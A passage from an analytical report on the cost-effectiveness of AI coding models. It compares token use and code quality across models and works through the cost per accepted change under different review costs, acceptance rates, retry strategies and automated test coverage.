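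Across companies, using more tokens did not produce tidier code. Cursor's Composer 2 used the fewest tokens of the 15 models, about 1.9 million per step, and Kimi K2.6 used the most, about 5.8 million. Kimi solved 10.7% of the steps and Composer 2 solved 6.1%, but Kimi's code was worse on both measures of quality.

Asking a model for tidier code costs more. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which wasteful patterns to avoid, erosion fell from 49% to 21% and verbosity from 32% to 21%, but the cost per step rose by 11%. The share of steps fully solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, though chance could explain that drop. A run may therefore cost less partly because the model did less to structure the code well. If a team compared GPT-5.5 with and without this instruction on cost and test results alone, the version without it would score better on both, despite its untidier code.

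Poor structure can also increase token use on later tasks. The average cost per step more than doubled between the first and last steps of a problem, even though agents changed a much smaller share of the code by the end. Much of that increase may come from having more code to read and more complicated requests, and the study doesn't separate these causes from poor structure. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, in which tidier code cut token use by 7% to 8%, is a better guide to the size of the effect. A new version that saves 5% on each task but leaves the codebase messier by a similar amount to the difference in that experiment could lose the whole saving on later tasks.

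### What an accepted change costs

Whether a less accurate model is worth its lower price depends mostly on what it costs to check its work. Suppose model A costs $2.00 per run and reviewers accept 60% of its changes, while model B costs $1.20 and reviewers accept 50%. The first section's formula then gives these costs per accepted change:

| Cost of each review | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
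| Nothing | $3.33 | $2.40 |
| $2.80 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| $30 | $53.33 | $62.40 |

Model B is 28% cheaper when review is free and 17% more expensive when each review costs $30. The two cost the same when a review costs $2.80, or less than two minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. A $30 review takes 20 minutes at that rate. METR had its maintainers record how long each review took but doesn't report the times, so a team would do better to time its own reviews than to use a figure from elsewhere. It should also count the time spent asking for corrections, which can be considerable, judging by the SWE-chat sessions.

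More of the saving from a cheaper model remains when quality is nearly equal, as with GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra. Suppose an Astra run costs $5 and a Sol run $1, each review costs $30, and reviewers accept 45% of Astra's changes and 44.5% of Sol's. Each accepted change then costs $77.78 with Astra and $69.66 with Sol, so Sol's 80% saving per run shrinks to about 10% per accepted change. That saving would disappear if Sol's true acceptance rate were about 40%, and FrontierCode may be too small to rule that out.

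The formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad change. If they miss one bad change in ten, about 9% of the changes merged from model B are faulty, compared with 6% from model A. Finding and repairing each faulty change later may cost far more than running either model.

It also assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. In practice, a model that misunderstands a task once will often do so again. Many teams would have an engineer take over after one rejection. If they do, model B saves $80 on runs over 100 tasks but leaves ten more tasks for the engineer. Model A is then cheaper if each of those tasks needs more than $8 of the engineer's time, or a little over five minutes at $90 an hour.

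### When trying more often wins

The economical model, B, has the advantage when a computer can check the result cheaply. For $6, a team can run model A three times or model B five times. If attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 94% of the time with A and 97% with B. Suppose an automatic check costs 10 cents per attempt and catches every failure, so a person reviews only one successful change. If the team retries until a change passes, the average total, including a $30 review, is $33.50 with A and $32.60 with B. This could apply to tasks such as making a calculation faster without changing its results, where a program can measure the speed and compare the results.

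For most changes, tests catch only some of the faults. Suppose 80% of A's attempts and 70% of B's pass the tests, and a person reviews only those, accepting 60% of all A's attempts and 50% of all B's. Each accepted change costs $43.50 with A and $44.60 with B, so A is still slightly cheaper, because reviewers reject a larger share of B's passing changes. But if only 67% of B's attempts passed the tests and reviewers accepted the same 50%, B's cost would fall to $42.80, below A's. A cheaper model that fails more often can therefore still cost less per accepted change if tests catch enough of its failures before review.

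A team could therefore make economical models more attractive by catching more faults automatically. Several of FrontierCode's checks would take very little effort on ordinary work, such as running the agent's new tests on the old code to confirm they fail, or flagging a change that touches unexpected files. A second model can look for duplicated code and poor design, although it uses tokens too and can be wrong. More specific faults, such as the half-converted warnings in the C++ project, are harder to catch automatically. FrontierCode catches the warnings because a maintainer wrote a criterion for them in advance, but on everyday work, reading the change would usually be quicker than writing a criterion.
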